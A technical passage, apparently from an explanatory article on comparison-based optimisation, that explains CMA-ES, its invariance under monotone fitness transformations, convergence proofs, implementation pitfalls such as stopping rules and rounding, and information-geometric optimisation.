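For κ = 2 the bound is √(d/T), so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. Jamieson and colleagues derive a bound with the same dependence on T and d for methods that use the noisy scores directly. They also give a comparison-based algorithm that searches along one random coordinate at a time and repeats each comparison until the answer reaches a set confidence level. Its shortfall is within a factor of about d of the lower bound, ignoring logarithms, so under their assumptions access to the scores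 can't improve the dependence on T.

The bounds require at least eight dimensions and a sufficiently large T. The bound for κ = 1 becomes zero if comparisons are never wrong, so that case still needs Teytaud and Gelly's counting argument. For κ > 1, the proof confines both the optimum and the candidates to a region that shrinks as T grows. This restriction matters because distant candidates can be more informative. On the curve −(x − x*)², the scores of r and −r differ by 4r|x*|, so a larger r makes a noisy comparison more reliable. Cauwet and Teytaud (2016) report in *Noisy Optimization* that the shortfall of evolutionary algorithms without large mutations on noisy quadratic functions falls at best like 1/√N after N evaluations, whereas stochastic gradient descent achieves 1/N.

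### Optimal in the worst case

Gelly and colleagues defend comparison-based methods with a worst-case theorem. It applies to any class of fitness functions in which each function has a single optimum and, whenever f is in the class, so is g(f) for every strictly increasing g. If some deterministic method comes within ε of the optimum after N evaluations for every function in the class, then a comparison-based method does too, with the same ε and N.

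The proof converts the original method into a comparison-based one by giving it substitute scores. The first candidate gets 0. If the ith candidate is the best so far, it gets the highest previous substitute score plus 1/i², and if it is the worst, it gets the lowest minus 1/i². A candidate that falls between two others gets the average of their substitute scores, and a tied candidate gets the same score as its equal. For example, real scores of 7, 12, 9 and 300 become 0, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.3125, and the last substitute score would be the same if the fourth real score were 13.

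The substitute scores have the same order as the real ones, so some strictly increasing function g maps the real scores, given by f, to the substitutes. The original method therefore behaves as if it were running on g(f). Since g(f) is in the class, the method comes within ε of the optimum of g(f), which is also the optimum of f.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the class contains every increasing transformation of its members. If no increasing distortion of the scores can be ruled out, discarding magnitudes loses nothing in the worst case. But if the fitness function is known to be close to quadratic, the class is much smaller and the theorem doesn't apply. Gelly and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns only robustness to increasing transformations.

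### What magnitudes are worth on a smooth problem

Suppose the fitness is −(x − 0.3)² and the user knows only that it is a quadratic with a peak. The candidates 0, 0.5 and 1 score −0.09, −0.04 and −0.49. Fitting a parabola to these scores gives the exact optimum, x = 0.3. The ranking alone shows only that the optimum lies between 0.25 and 0.5, because 0.5 beats 0 and 0 beats 1.

If the curvature is the same in every direction, d + 2 suitably chosen noise-free evaluations determine the optimum in d dimensions. With ten variables, that is 12 evaluations, whereas a method that uses only comparisons needs at least 90 comparisons to reach an accuracy of 0.001.

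This advantage depends on the shape of the scores. Cubing the three scores moves the fitted parabola's peak from 0.3 to about 0.25. Newton's method, which uses slope and curvature to choose its next point, reaches the peak of −x² in one step, but on −√|x| it triples its distance from the peak at every step. A comparison-based method behaves identically on both functions because they rank points in the same order.

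Gelly and colleagues tested the trade-off with L-BFGS-B, a relative of BFGS that estimates slopes from differences between scores. They ran it on standard test functions with both the original scores and substitute scores like those in their proof, except that the steps were 1 instead of 1/i². The table shows how far the best candidate fell short of the optimum after 256 evaluations on the simplest function, where fitness is a constant minus the squared distance from the optimum. Hooke–Jeeves is a comparison-based method that tries steps along one coordinate at a time.

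| Method | 2 variables | 10 variables | 50 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS-B, original scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L-BFGS-B, substitute scores | 2,811 | 44,111 | 327,274 |
| Hooke–Jeeves | 0 | 0.7 | 5,858 |
| CMA-ES | 0 | 271 | 85,855 |
| Random search | 10 | 15,323 | 195,841 |

With 50 variables, L-BFGS-B found the optimum, while CMA-ES, which completed only about 18 generations, was still far from it. With substitute scores, L-BFGS-B did worse than random search in every column. On the other five functions, Hooke–Jeeves beat L-BFGS-B with 50 variables even when both used the original scores, partly because L-BFGS-B used 51 of its 256 evaluations on each estimate of the slopes.

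## CMA-ES step by step

Two Python versions of CMA-ES had more than 60 million downloads by March 2024, according to Gissler, Wolf and colleagues (2024) in *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES*. The algorithm learns in which directions to take long or short steps without using the size of fitness differences. Fitness appears in only one of its formulas, which makes its invariance easy to prove.

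### One generation

Between generations, CMA-ES stores a centre m, a step size σ, a covariance matrix C and two evolution paths, p_σ and p_c, which are running averages of recent steps. With d variables, the centre and the paths are lists of d numbers and C is d × d. The user chooses the first m and σ. C normally starts as the identity matrix I, which makes the search distribution round, and both paths start at zero. *Convergence proof of CMA-ES* (Gissler, 2024) divides a generation into sampling, sorting, averaging and updating.

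To sample, the method draws λ random vectors z₁, …, z_λ whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. It turns each of them into a candidate:

yₖ = C^(1/2) zₖ and xₖ = m + σyₖ.

Here C^(1/2) is the matrix that is symmetric, has positive eigenvalues, and squares to C. It stretches the round cloud of random vectors into an ellipsoid, and σ sets the ellipsoid's overall size.

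The method then evaluates the candidates and sorts them. If x₍ᵢ₎ is the ith best candidate, then

f(x₍₁₎) ≥ f(x₍₂₎) ≥ … ≥ f(x₍λ₎).

**This sorting is the only place where fitness enters.** All later formulas use the order of the candidates and their positions.

Next comes a weighted average of the best μ steps, which moves the centre:

⟨y⟩ = w₁y₍₁₎ + … + w_μ y₍μ₎ and m ← m + c_m σ⟨y⟩.

The weights are positive, add up to one and decrease from the best candidate to the μth. With the usual learning rate c_m = 1, the new centre is the weighted mean of the best μ candidates. Suppose the centre is (0, 0), fitness is −(a − 3)² − (b − 1)² for a candidate (a, b), and the batch is (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). The scores are −5, −9, −13 and −17. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the best two, the centre moves to (0.8, 0.2). Cubing the scores gives −125, −729, −2,197 and −4,913, and the centre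 still moves to (0.8, 0.2).

The path p_σ controls the step size:

p_σ ← (1 − c_σ)p_σ + √(c_σ(2 − c_σ)μ_eff) · C^(−1/2)⟨y⟩,

σ ← σ · exp((c_σ/d_σ)(‖p_σ‖/L − 1)).

L is the average length of a vector of d standard Gaussian numbers, and μ_eff = 1/(w₁² + … + w_μ²) is roughly the number of candidates that contribute to the average. The square root keeps the path's typical length near L when the ranking is random. If successive steps point the same way, the path grows longer than L and σ rises, because the method could cover the same distance in fewer, larger steps. If the steps cancel out, the path is shorter than L and σ falls.

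The last two formulas change the shape of the distribution:

p_c ← (1 − c_c)p_c + √(c_c(2 − c_c)μ_eff) · ⟨y⟩,

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)C + c₁p_c p_cᵀ + c_μ(w₁y₍₁₎y₍₁₎ᵀ + … + w_μ y₍μ₎y₍μ₎ᵀ).

For a vector v, the matrix vvᵀ has the entry vᵢvⱼ in row i and column j, and it represents spread only along v. The c₁ term (the rank-one update) therefore stretches the distribution along the recent path of the centre, and the c_μ term (the rank-μ update) stretches it along the steps that led to good candidates. The rank-μ update and the move of the centre are steps along a natural gradient, as Hamano, Shirakawa and Nomura explain in *Natural Gradient Interpretation of Rank-One Update in CMA-ES* (2024).

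Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives default settings as functions of d, and advises users to change little apart from increasing λ. For ten variables, his formulas give these values:

| Setting | Value for d = 10 |
|---|---|
| Candidates per generation, λ | 10 |
| Candidates in the average, μ | 5 |
| Weights w₁ to w₅ | 0.46, 0.27, 0.16, 0.09, 0.03 |
| Path rates c_σ and c_c | 0.28 and 0.29 |
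| Step-size damping d_σ | 1.28 |
| Covariance rates c₁ and c_μ | 0.015 and 0.020 |

With these settings, a path 20% longer than L raises the step size by about 4.5%. The covariance matrix changes more slowly, keeping about 96% of its old value in each generation. Hansen's full version also pauses the update of p_c when p_σ is unusually long, and gives negative weights to the worse half of the batch, which shrinks C along the steps to those points. Both additions depend only on ranks and positions.

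On a fitness function with a quadratic peak, C approaches the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, with its sign reversed for a peak) up to a constant factor. Experiments support this well, though Hansen notes that a rigorous proof is missing. Rankings show only the shape of the curvature, not its scale. If g is a strictly increasing transformation with a positive slope at the peak value of f, the Hessian of g(f) at the peak is that of f multiplied by this slope, so g changes only the constant factor that CMA-ES doesn't learn.

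### Why f and g(f) produce the same run

Auger and Hansen proved by induction that, for comparison-based methods without a covariance matrix, applying a strictly increasing g to the fitness function leaves the run unchanged. To extend their proof to CMA-ES, we only need to check that if its five stored quantities are equal in the runs with and without g at one generation, they are also equal at the next.

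Suppose a run on f and a run on g(f) start with the same five stored quantities and receive the same random vectors. If the stored quantities agree at the start of a generation, both runs draw the same candidates, because the sampling formulas use only m, σ, C and the random vectors. With a fixed rule for ties, both runs also sort the candidates in the same order. The remaining formulas use only the stored quantities, the sorted steps and fixed constants, so the runs also agree at the start of the next generation.

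The proof still holds if the updates change, as long as they use the scores only to rank candidates. For example, Uchida and colleagues describe a step-size rule that can replace p_σ. It places two test candidates on opposite sides of the centre, along the line of the centre's last step, and compares their ranks.

The Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy, which is closely related to CMA-ES, also uses a Gaussian but estimates the curvature from fitness values. *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020) explains that it is invariant under positive affine transformations of fitness but not under all strictly increasing ones.

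### Changing the variables instead of the fitness

CMA-ES has a separate invariance that concerns the search space. Let A be an invertible matrix and b a vector, and suppose the search runs on f(Ax + b) instead of f(x), for instance because someone has changed the units of some variables or mixed them together. If the original run starts from m and C, the new run has to start from

A⁻¹(m − b) and A⁻¹C(A⁻¹)ᵀ,

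with the same σ. When its candidates pass through Ax + b, they have the same distribution as the candidates of the original run, and so the same distribution of scores. The updates of the centre and the covariance matrix preserve this correspondence. If the original run starts with C = I, the new one needs the starting matrix A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ, which is the condition Hansen gives.

Hansen lists this invariance for every invertible A. With the formulas above, it is exact only for rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling and combinations of these, because of the step-size path. For other matrices, C^(−1/2) can rotate successive steps by slightly different angles in the two runs, so the path lengths, and therefore the step sizes, differ slightly.

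Changing the variables requires adjusting the starting state, but transforming the fitness does not. Someone who switches one variable from metres to millimetres and keeps C = I begins a different search, with steps a thousand times too short in that variable. CMA-ES can learn the right scale, but this takes evaluations, and Hansen notes that performance becomes uniform only after the method has adapted. He suggests setting the diagonal entries of the initial C to the squared widths of the search intervals, and rescaling the variables if the widths differ by several orders of magnitude.

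### How invariance helps to prove convergence

CMA-ES is invariant under strictly increasing transformations g, so its runs on f and g(f) are the same. Every convergence theorem for f therefore also holds for g(f), even when g(f) has jumps. This invariance also helps to prove such theorems.

The usual aim is *linear convergence*, which means that the distance to the optimum x* shrinks by a roughly constant factor per generation in the long run:

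(1/t) · ln‖m_t − x*‖ → −CR, with CR > 0.

If CR is 0.01, for example, the distance falls by about 1% per generation, so each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 230 generations.

A function is *scaling-invariant* around x* if moving any two points closer to x* or further from it by the same factor never changes which of them is better. In symbols, for all x and y and every a > 0,

f(x* + x) ≥ f(x* + y) exactly when f(x* + ax) ≥ f(x* + ay).

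The negative squared distance from x* is scaling-invariant around x*. The function −(√|x₁| + … + √|x_d|) is scaling-invariant around zero, even though its contours bend inwards. Any strictly increasing transformation of a scaling-invariant function is also scaling-invariant, because the definition depends only on comparisons between function values.

Consider a simpler evolution strategy that adapts m and σ but keeps C = I, and uses only the current generation's average step Y to set the step size. Its normalised state is q = (m − x*)/σ, the position of the centre relative to the optimum, measured in step sizes. On a scaling-invariant function, the candidates m + σzₖ rank in the same order as x* + q + zₖ. The average step Y therefore depends only on q and the new random vectors. If Γ(Y) is the factor by which the step size changes, the next normalised state is

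q′ = (q + c_m Y)/Γ(Y).

The step size σ no longer appears, so q is a Markov chain, a random sequence whose next state depends only on the current one and new random numbers. A method that used fitness differences would normally lack this property, because those differences change as the search approaches the optimum.

If the Markov chain q settles into a stable distribution, the average of ln Γ(Y) over many generations approaches a constant, −CR. Since ln‖m − x*‖ = ln σ + ln‖q‖ and ln‖q‖ grows too slowly to matter, the distance to the optimum changes at the same rate as the step size.

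Auger and Hansen developed this approach, and in *Global linear convergence of Evolution Strategies with recombination on scaling-invariant functions* (2021), Touré, Auger and Hansen applied it to strategies that average several candidates. They proved that, for smooth scaling-invariant functions, the limit exists if the step size grows on average on a plain slope. As Gissler points out in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (2026), this does not show whether CR is positive, so a further argument has to rule out divergence.

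CMA-ES is harder to analyse because its normalised state also includes a matrix and two paths. Gissler and colleagues proved in 2024 that, on scaling-invariant functions, this larger state is still a Markov chain that is irreducible (it can get from any state to the same essential part of the state space), aperiodic (it doesn't move through regions in a fixed cycle) and a "T-chain" (its transition probabilities satisfy a continuity condition). They called this a first major step towards a convergence proof, since they had yet to show that the chain settles down. Their proof covers a version of CMA-ES without negative weights and assumes that exact ties have probability zero.

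Gissler's doctoral thesis of the same year proved that CMA-ES converges linearly on ellipsoidal functions, whose contours are ellipsoids of the same shape around a single optimum. This class includes all quadratic peaks and their strictly increasing transformations, but no function with several peaks.

### Reliable convergence to the wrong peak

A continuous scaling-invariant function can't have a second isolated peak. Suppose some point x other than x* were better than all its near neighbours. Scaling can move x to any other point on the ray from x* through x without changing any comparisons, so every point on that ray would also be better than its near neighbours. But the lowest point on any stretch of the ray can't be better than its neighbours on that stretch. The Markov-chain argument above therefore doesn't apply to most fitness functions that people use in practice.

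Gissler's 2026 theorem removes this restriction for searches that start near a peak. Around the peak x*, the second derivatives of f must not change abruptly, and f must curve downward in every direction at x*. The theorem requires almost nothing of f elsewhere, and x* may be a poor local optimum. For any tolerated probability of failure, say 1%, a search that starts close enough to x* with a small enough step size converges linearly to x* with probability at least 99%. The rate is the same as on the quadratic function that best fits f at x*. Convergence to x* can't be guaranteed because a Gaussian can always produce a candidate far away, near another peak.

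The proof compares the run on f with a run on the quadratic. As the step size σ shrinks, f becomes closer to quadratic at the scale of a batch. If the centre is within σ^(−1/4) step sizes of the peak, the two functions rank a batch differently with probability at most a constant times σ^(1/8). Since σ falls by a roughly constant factor per generation, these probabilities add up to a small total. With high probability, the two functions therefore give the same rankings from some generation on, and the run on f continues exactly as a run on the quadratic would from the same state with the same random numbers. This can happen even if no function g turns one into the other. The change from f to the quadratic is search-preserving only with high probability and only near the peak.

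The theorem covers a strategy with no covariance adaptation and no evolution path, so it does not apply to CMA-ES. It also requires a small learning rate c_m and strong damping of the step size, but Gissler gives no explicit values for either. Based on numerical evidence, he believes that the rate is also positive with default settings. He leaves covariance adaptation to future work.

He illustrated the result on the Rastrigin function, a standard test problem with a regular grid of peaks. As a fitness to maximise, it is

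f(x) = −10d − (x₁² − 10 cos 2πx₁) − … − (x_d² − 10 cos 2πx_d).

The global optimum is at the origin and scores 0. Around it, a local peak lies close to every point with whole-number coordinates. Gissler used ten variables, ten candidates per generation and a learning rate of 0.2, a fifth of the usual value.

In the first experiment, he plotted twenty runs that started 0.05 away from a peak with a step size of 0.01. He did this for the global optimum and for a local peak near (1, 1, 0, …, 0), which scores about −1.99. The runs converged linearly to the peak they started beside, at the same rate as on that peak's quadratic model. This is plausible because a typical first candidate lay about 0.03 from the centre, while neighbouring peaks are about 1 apart.

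In the second experiment, he varied the starting distance from the global optimum and the initial step size, and measured how often the search converged to that optimum. He made 500 independent runs for each combination, enough to estimate the probability of convergence with a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. That probability was close to one when the search started near the optimum with a small step size.

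So a search can be invariant under every strictly increasing transformation and still converge, almost every time, to an inferior peak. Replacing f with exp(1000f) would not draw the search away from the peak at −1.99. It makes the global optimum's score vastly larger than the local peak's, but the rankings stay the same, so in exact arithmetic the search visits the same candidates and ends at the same peak.

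Changing the search can help. Hansen recommends choosing the starting distribution so that the optimum probably lies within three step sizes of the centre in each variable. If the user expects the optimum to lie between a and b in every variable, he suggests a starting step size of 0.3(b − a). He also recommends restarting with larger and larger populations, which are better at avoiding local optima but converge more slowly.

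### Where software breaks the guarantee

The proof that the runs are identical assumes that the search never stops, the arithmetic is exact, and the algorithm uses fitness only for sorting. Real programs often violate all three assumptions.

Many programs stop when fitness no longer changes much. One of Hansen's rules, TolFun, stops a run when the range of the best scores from recent generations and all scores from the current one falls below a tolerance such as 10⁻¹². For ten variables and ten candidates per generation, "recent" means the last 40 generations. If every score is divided by 1,000, this rule stops the run when the original scores still differ by up to 10⁻⁹. The scaled and original runs visit the same candidates until the scaled run stops, but the original run may continue and find a better one.

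A stopping rule that only checks whether fitness has improved can also depend on the fitness scale. Hansen's Stagnation rule checks whether the best and median scores of later generations are better than those of earlier ones. With an even number of candidates, the usual median is the average of the two middle scores. If these are 1 and 9 in one generation and 4 and 5 in another, the medians are 5 and 4.5, so the first generation looks better. Taking the square root of every score changes the medians to 2 and about 2.12, so the second looks better. Stopping after a fixed number of evaluations avoids the problem, as does Hansen's TolX rule, which stops the run when the search distribution has become very narrow.

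Penalties for leaving the permitted region can change the ranking of candidates if the program subtracts them after transforming the fitness scores. Suppose one candidate is inside the region and scores 3, while another is outside and scores 5 with a penalty of 1. The second wins by 4 to 3. If the original scores are divided by ten but the penalty stays the same, the first wins by 0.3 to −0.5. Even a positive affine transformation can therefore change the ranking. Subtracting the penalty before the transformation would preserve it.

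Hansen describes a safer penalty for cases where the optimum is well inside the permitted region. Converted to maximisation, it gives every forbidden candidate x the score

f_min − ‖x − x₀‖,

where f_min is lower than the score of any permitted candidate and x₀ is a fixed permitted point, preferably near the middle. Forbidden candidates then always rank below permitted ones, and among themselves they rank by distance from x₀. Strictly increasing transformations of the original fitness don't alter this order, provided the user also moves f_min below all the transformed scores. Redrawing forbidden candidates until they fall inside the region doesn't involve fitness at all.

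Rounding can break the guarantee even when the formula is strictly increasing. Computers usually store numbers in double precision, with about 16 significant digits. The function 1 − exp(−f) is strictly increasing, so scores of 40 and 50 should remain distinct. But exp(−40) is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the largest number below 1 that the computer can store is about 10⁻¹⁶ away from 1, so both results round to exactly 1. The same happens to all scores above about 37.4, which turns the upper end of the fitness function into a plateau.

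Once a whole batch lies on this plateau, the program ranks the candidates by its tie-breaking rule, such as the order in which it drew them. Selection is then random, and the centre drifts with no tendency to improve. Some implementations also increase the step size when several candidates tie, even if the ties are false. Hansen suggests treating such flat fitness as a reason to stop and reconsider the fitness function.

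Adding a constant can have the same effect. Adding 10¹⁷ to the scores 1, 2 and 3 makes all three equal, because adjacent double-precision numbers of that size are 16 apart. Subtracting a constant before the rounding can prevent this. The function −exp(−f) differs from 1 − exp(−f) only by the constant 1, but its values at f = 40 and f = 50 are about −4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and −2 × 10⁻²², which remain distinct in double precision.

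## Information-geometric optimisation

CMA-ES ignores the scale of fitness because it uses only the fitness order of its candidates. Ollivier and colleagues instead started with the changes that should not affect a search and derived a method from them, information-geometric optimisation (IGO). IGO turns any smooth family of probability distributions into a search method, whether the candidates are bit strings, lists of numbers or something else. Part of CMA-ES is a special case of IGO.

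### Replacing fitness with its quantile

The user first picks a family of search distributions P_θ, where the parameters θ identify one member of the family. For Gaussians in one dimension, θ can be the mean m and the variance v. For strings of n bits, θ can be each bit's probability of being 1. The search adjusts θ and should end with nearly all the probability on the best candidates.

The method must score distributions to decide where to move. The obvious score, expected fitness (the average of f(x) over draws from P_θ), depends on the fitness scale. Suppose one distribution produces a fitness of 1,000 once in a hundred draws and 0 otherwise, while another always produces 1. Their expected fitness is 10 and 1, so the first scores higher. After the strictly increasing transformation ln(1 + f), the averages are about 0.07 and 0.69, so the second scores higher.

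IGO instead replaces the fitness of each candidate with its quantile under the current distribution:

q(x) = the probability that a new draw scores higher than x.

Good candidates have quantiles near 0. If the current distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and f(x) = x, the candidates 0, 1 and 2 have quantiles of 0.50, 0.16 and 0.02. They have the same quantiles under exp(f), because the definition uses only comparisons.

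The user also chooses a non-increasing selection function w on [0, 1], and each candidate x gets the weight W(x) = w(q(x)). A common choice of w gives the same positive weight to the best fraction of the distribution and zero to the rest. If candidates tie, IGO gives each the average of w over the range of quantiles they occupy together.

Invariance does not determine w, just as it did not determine the weights in rank selection. Ollivier and colleagues note that rewarding the better half of the batch is often not selective enough for Gaussians. When fitness is minus the squared distance from the optimum, the ideal share to reward is, in theory, about 27%, provided the batch is no larger than the number of variables.

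### Why the weights stay fixed during a step

The weights depend on the current distribution, which causes a problem when the method searches for a better one. Suppose the weight w is 1 for the better half of the distribution and 0 for the rest. Half of any distribution lies in its own better half (ignoring ties), so if the weights changed along with θ, the average weight would be ½ for every θ and its gradient would be zero.

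IGO therefore calculates the weights from the current distribution P_θₜ, holds them fixed, and asks how θ should change to increase

J(θ) = the average of W_θₜ(x) over draws from P_θ.

In the Gaussian example, the better half is everything above 0. Moving the mean from 0 to 0.1 raises the probability of sampling a point above 0 from 0.50 to 0.54, so J has a nonzero gradient. After the move, IGO recalculates the quantiles, which returns the average weight to ½ before the next step.

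### The natural gradient

An ordinary gradient gives the direction in which J rises fastest for a step of a given size in θ. But equal steps in θ can have very different effects on the distribution. Moving a Gaussian's mean by 0.1 barely changes which candidates it produces if its standard deviation is 1, but changes almost all of them if its standard deviation is 0.01.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures such differences. From P to Q, it is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over draws from P. It is 0.005 for the first of the two moves above and 50 for the second. For small changes δθ, it is approximately

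½ · δθᵀ I(θ) δθ.

I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix. Its (i, j) entry is the average, over x drawn from P_θ, of the product of the partial derivatives of ln P_θ(x) with respect to θᵢ and θⱼ.

The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. It gives the direction in which J rises fastest for a given Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance v, the Fisher information is 1/v, so the natural gradient is v times the ordinary one. The same ordinary gradient therefore moves the mean less when the variance is smaller.

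Ollivier and colleagues also connect this choice of distance with diversity. If the search starts from a uniform distribution over finitely many candidates, the first small steps along the natural gradient improve J with the smallest possible loss of entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. They tested this on a simple function with two optima, using restricted Boltzmann machines, a family of distributions on bit strings that can have several peaks. The natural gradient led to a distribution that covered both optima, while the ordinary gradient always led to one concentrated on a single optimum. The entropy result holds only near the start, and they tested only this simple function.

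### The flow and its sampled version

In the ideal version of IGO, θ changes continuously and always follows the natural gradient of J:

dθ/dt = I(θₜ)⁻¹ · average of W_θₜ(x) · ∂ln P_θ(x)/∂θ,

where x is a draw from P_θₜ and the slopes are those at θₜ. Ollivier and colleagues call this the IGO flow. The logarithm appears because the slope of P equals P times the slope of ln P, which turns the gradient into an average over draws from the current distribution. The formula doesn't involve the slope of f, so f may have jumps.

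A program approximates the flow by drawing λ candidates, ranking them, and taking a step of length δt. The candidate with rank r, counted from 1 for the best, gets the weight

ŵ = w((r − ½)/λ)/λ,

and the update is

θ ← θ + δt · (ŵ₁G₁ + … + ŵ_λG_λ),

where Gₖ is the natural gradient of ln P_θ(xₖ). For a Gaussian, Gₖ is simply xₖ − m for the mean and (xₖ − m)² − v for the variance.

Take a Gaussian with mean m = 0 and variance 1, the samples −1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the fitness f(x) = x. Let w be 1 for the better half of the samples and 0 for the rest. The samples 1 and 2 each get a weight of ¼, so the mean moves by δt · (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75δt. A method that estimates the gradient of expected fitness from the same samples would instead move the mean by δt times the average of f(xₖ)(xₖ − m). The table shows how far each method moves the mean, in multiples of δt.

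| Method | Fitness x | Fitness exp(x) | Fitness x + 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGO | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gradient of expected fitness | 1.56 | 4.49 | 64.06 |

The last entry is due to sampling error. Adding a constant to the fitness does not change the exact gradient of its expected value, because the deviations xₖ − m average zero in the long run. For these four samples they average 0.625, and the constant multiplies that error by 100.

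IGO has a milder version of the same problem in its weight function w. Adding a constant to every weight leaves the flow unchanged but changes the step computed from λ samples by an amount that shrinks like 1/√λ.

Ollivier and colleagues prove that the sampled step converges to the ideal one as the batch size λ grows. The usual law of large numbers isn't enough to prove this, because each candidate's weight depends on the whole batch. They don't give a batch size at which the two steps are close, but they presume it would be larger than those used in practice.

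They also show that the fitness function can't make the flow arbitrarily fast. The flow's speed, measured by the Fisher matrix, is at most the standard deviation of w over [0, 1], which is ½ if w is 1 for the better half and 0 for the rest. With this w, a Gaussian of fixed unit variance moves at a speed of about 0.40 on a linear fitness function, however steep the function is.

### Three invariances

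The IGO flow has three exact invariances:

- **Fitness.** Replacing f with g(f), where g is strictly increasing, leaves the path unchanged.
- **Parametrisation.** The path through the family of distributions is the same whether θ contains, say, the variance or the standard deviation.
- **Search space.** If someone relabels the candidates in a way that turns every member of the family into another member, the search on the relabelled problem is the relabelled original search, provided its starting distribution is relabelled too.

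The sampled version remains exactly invariant under strictly increasing transformations of the fitness function, for every sample size λ and step size δt, because it uses scores only to rank the batch. It doesn't need a tie-breaking rule, since it averages the weights over all possible orders of the tied candidates.

Invariance under changes to the search space depends on the family of distributions. The family of all Gaussians is preserved by any map from x to Ax + b with A invertible, but the family of round Gaussians is not preserved by stretching along one axis. With all Gaussians, and with the mean and covariance matrix as parameters, the sampled version also has exact affine invariance. Full CMA-ES has it only for some matrices A, because of its step-size path.

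Parametrisation invariance is only approximate for finite steps. The flow follows a curve through the family, while a finite step follows a straight line in the chosen parameters. A straight line in the variance is a curve in the standard deviation. The next table continues the four-sample example and gives the variance after one step from a variance of 1.

| Parameters | δt = 1 | δt = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
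| Mean and second moment (the average of x²) | 1.19 | 1.0694 |
| Mean and variance | 1.75 | 1.0750 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 1.89 | 1.0764 |
| Mean and logarithm of the variance | 2.12 | 1.0779 |

Cutting the step to a tenth reduces the largest gap to about a hundredth of its size, from 0.93 to 0.0085, because the differences are proportional to δt² when δt is small. With the ordinary gradient, the choice of parameters matters even for tiny steps. The variance would rise by about 0.375δt if the program stored the variance and by about 1.5δt if it stored the standard deviation.

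Rewriting a program to store standard deviations may therefore change the search, even though the fitness function is the same. But a strictly increasing transformation of fitness changes nothing in any row of the table.

### The same step as a weighted fit

A second description of IGO does not mention gradients. Suppose we refit the distribution to its own draws after giving slightly more importance to the good ones. For a small ε, choose θ to maximise

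(1 − ε) · average of ln P_θ(x) + ε · average of W(x) ln P_θ(x),

where both averages are over draws from the current distribution. The first term alone is greatest when nothing changes. The second pulls the distribution towards candidates with high weights. Ollivier and colleagues prove that, as ε shrinks, the solution differs from the current θ by ε times the IGO step, with an error proportional to ε². The flow is therefore the only one that continuously refits the distribution in this way.

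Keeping ε at a fixed step size δt gives IGO-ML (for maximum likelihood), which does not depend on the parametrisation. It coincides with ordinary IGO when the distributions form an exponential family, as Gaussians do, and the program stores the right averages (for a Gaussian, the mean and second moment). This is the first row of the table above.

With δt = 1 and equal weights for the best fraction of the batch, IGO-ML becomes the cross-entropy method, which discards the old distribution and fits a new one to the best candidates. Many users smooth that method by averaging its old and new parameters. For Gaussians stored as mean and variance, the smoothed method is not an IGO method, even for very small steps. The smoothing makes the variance too small and often stops the search early.

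### Two familiar algorithms

Population-based incremental learning (PBIL) is a 1990s algorithm for optimising strings of bits. It stores a probability θᵢ that bit i is 1, draws a batch of strings using these probabilities, and shifts each θᵢ towards the values of bit i in the best strings.

IGO leads to the same rule. The derivative of ln P_θ(x) with respect to θᵢ is 1/θᵢ if xᵢ is 1 and −1/(1 − θᵢ) if xᵢ is 0. The inverse Fisher matrix multiplies this by θᵢ(1 − θᵢ), which gives xᵢ − θᵢ in both cases. For example, with three probabilities starting at 0.5 and δt = 0.1, a best string of 110 with weight 1 changes the probabilities to 0.55, 0.55 and 0.45.

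PBIL's weights are usually positive, so if the first bit is 1 in most of the good strings, PBIL makes a 1 more likely in that position even if most of the bad strings also start with 1. The compact genetic algorithm, another case of IGO, avoids this by drawing two strings and giving them opposite weights, so the probabilities don't change for bits on which the strings agree.

For Gaussians with mean m and covariance matrix C, IGO gives the mean and rank-μ updates of CMA-ES with equal learning rates. Full CMA-ES normally uses different rates for m and C. It also adds the rank-one update and the step-size path, which do not follow from IGO.

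### A threshold that never falls

Ollivier and colleagues use a quantile of the scores to measure the progress of IGO. An increase in J does not by itself show progress, because IGO changes its weights after every step, and expected fitness is unsuitable because it depends on the scale. Suppose w is positive and constant for the best share q of the distribution and zero for the rest. They prove that the threshold score, which exactly this share reaches, never falls along the flow. With q = ½, for example, the median fitness never gets worse. If no score has positive probability, the threshold strictly increases until the distribution stops changing.

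Akimoto and Ollivier (2013), in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, extended the theorem to finite steps. It holds for IGO-ML with any step size up to 1 and an infinitely large batch, if each step has a unique solution.

The proof combines two inequalities. Suppose Y is the best fraction q of the current distribution, and the weights are scaled so that W is 1/q on Y. Then J(θ) is the probability of Y under P_θ divided by q, so J is 1 before the step. If J is above 1 after the step, more than a fraction q of the new draws reach the old threshold, so the new threshold is at least as high.

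Now let H(θ) be the average of W(x) ln P_θ(x) over draws from the old distribution. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which gives

ln J(θ_new) ≥ H(θ_new) − H(θ_old).

Since θ_new maximises the weighted fit in the previous subsection, with ε = δt, comparing its value with that of θ_old gives

H(θ_new) − H(θ_old) ≥ ((1 − δt)/δt) · KL,

where KL is the divergence from the old distribution to the new one. The right side can't be negative for δt ≤ 1, and uniqueness makes the inequality strict whenever the distribution changes. It follows that the new distribution lands in Y with probability at least q · exp(KL · (1 − δt)/δt).

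With fitness f(x) = x, q = ½ and δt = 0.5, one update takes a Gaussian from mean 0 and variance 1 to mean 0.40 and variance 0.84. The bound guarantees that at least 55% of new draws land above the old median, and in fact 67% do.

The permitted step size δt does not depend on f, unlike in ordinary gradient ascent. On the function −ax², for example, a gradient ascent step improves the score only if δt is below 1/a, so multiplying the fitness by ten divides this limit by ten.

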